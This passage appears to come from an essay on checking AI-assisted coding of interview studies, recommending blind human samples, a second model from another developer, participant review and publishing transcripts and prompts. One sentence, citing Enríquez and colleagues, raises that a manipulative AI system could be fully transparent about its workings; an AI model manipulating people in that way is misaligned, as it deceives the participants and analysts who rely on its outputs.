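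The blind human sample is the best protection against a missing category, if the coders write their own codes before they see the model's. A random sample of 200 interviews has an 87% chance of including at least one person with a view that 1% of participants hold, and a 63% chance if 0.5% hold it. The coder then has to recognise the view as new, so people from different backgrounds should read the sample. Statistically correcting the model's counts can't reveal a view that has no category.

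Adding a model from another developer costs much less and helps find passages that need a person's attention. The team should keep the models' readings separate, as Najera and colleagues recommend, and avoid models that share a base model or were trained on each other's output.

Asking participants to approve the results works best when each person first checks the account of her own interview, then reads the combined summary and is asked to add what is missing. A yes-or-no question about the whole summary would be easier to run but would mostly measure whether people objected to its wording.

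Published transcripts let critics run analyses that the team did not think of or did not want to do. Anthropic's release of 1,250 interviews shows that transcripts can be published with consent, although people who discuss their health or employer may reasonably refuse. Outsiders also need the prompts, the codebook and the exact model version. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) argues that public bodies should keep prompts under version control, so that people can trace an output to the instructions behind it and contest them. But as Enríquez and colleagues point out, a manipulative system could be fully open about how it works. Publishing a bad category helps fix it only if someone has time to reanalyse the interviews and the developer has agreed to respond.

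If a project can afford only one of these, the blind sample is the best choice because it can reveal a value that no later round of coding would recover. Publishing those 200 transcripts, where participants consent, would add little to the cost and let someone outside the company check the human coders too.
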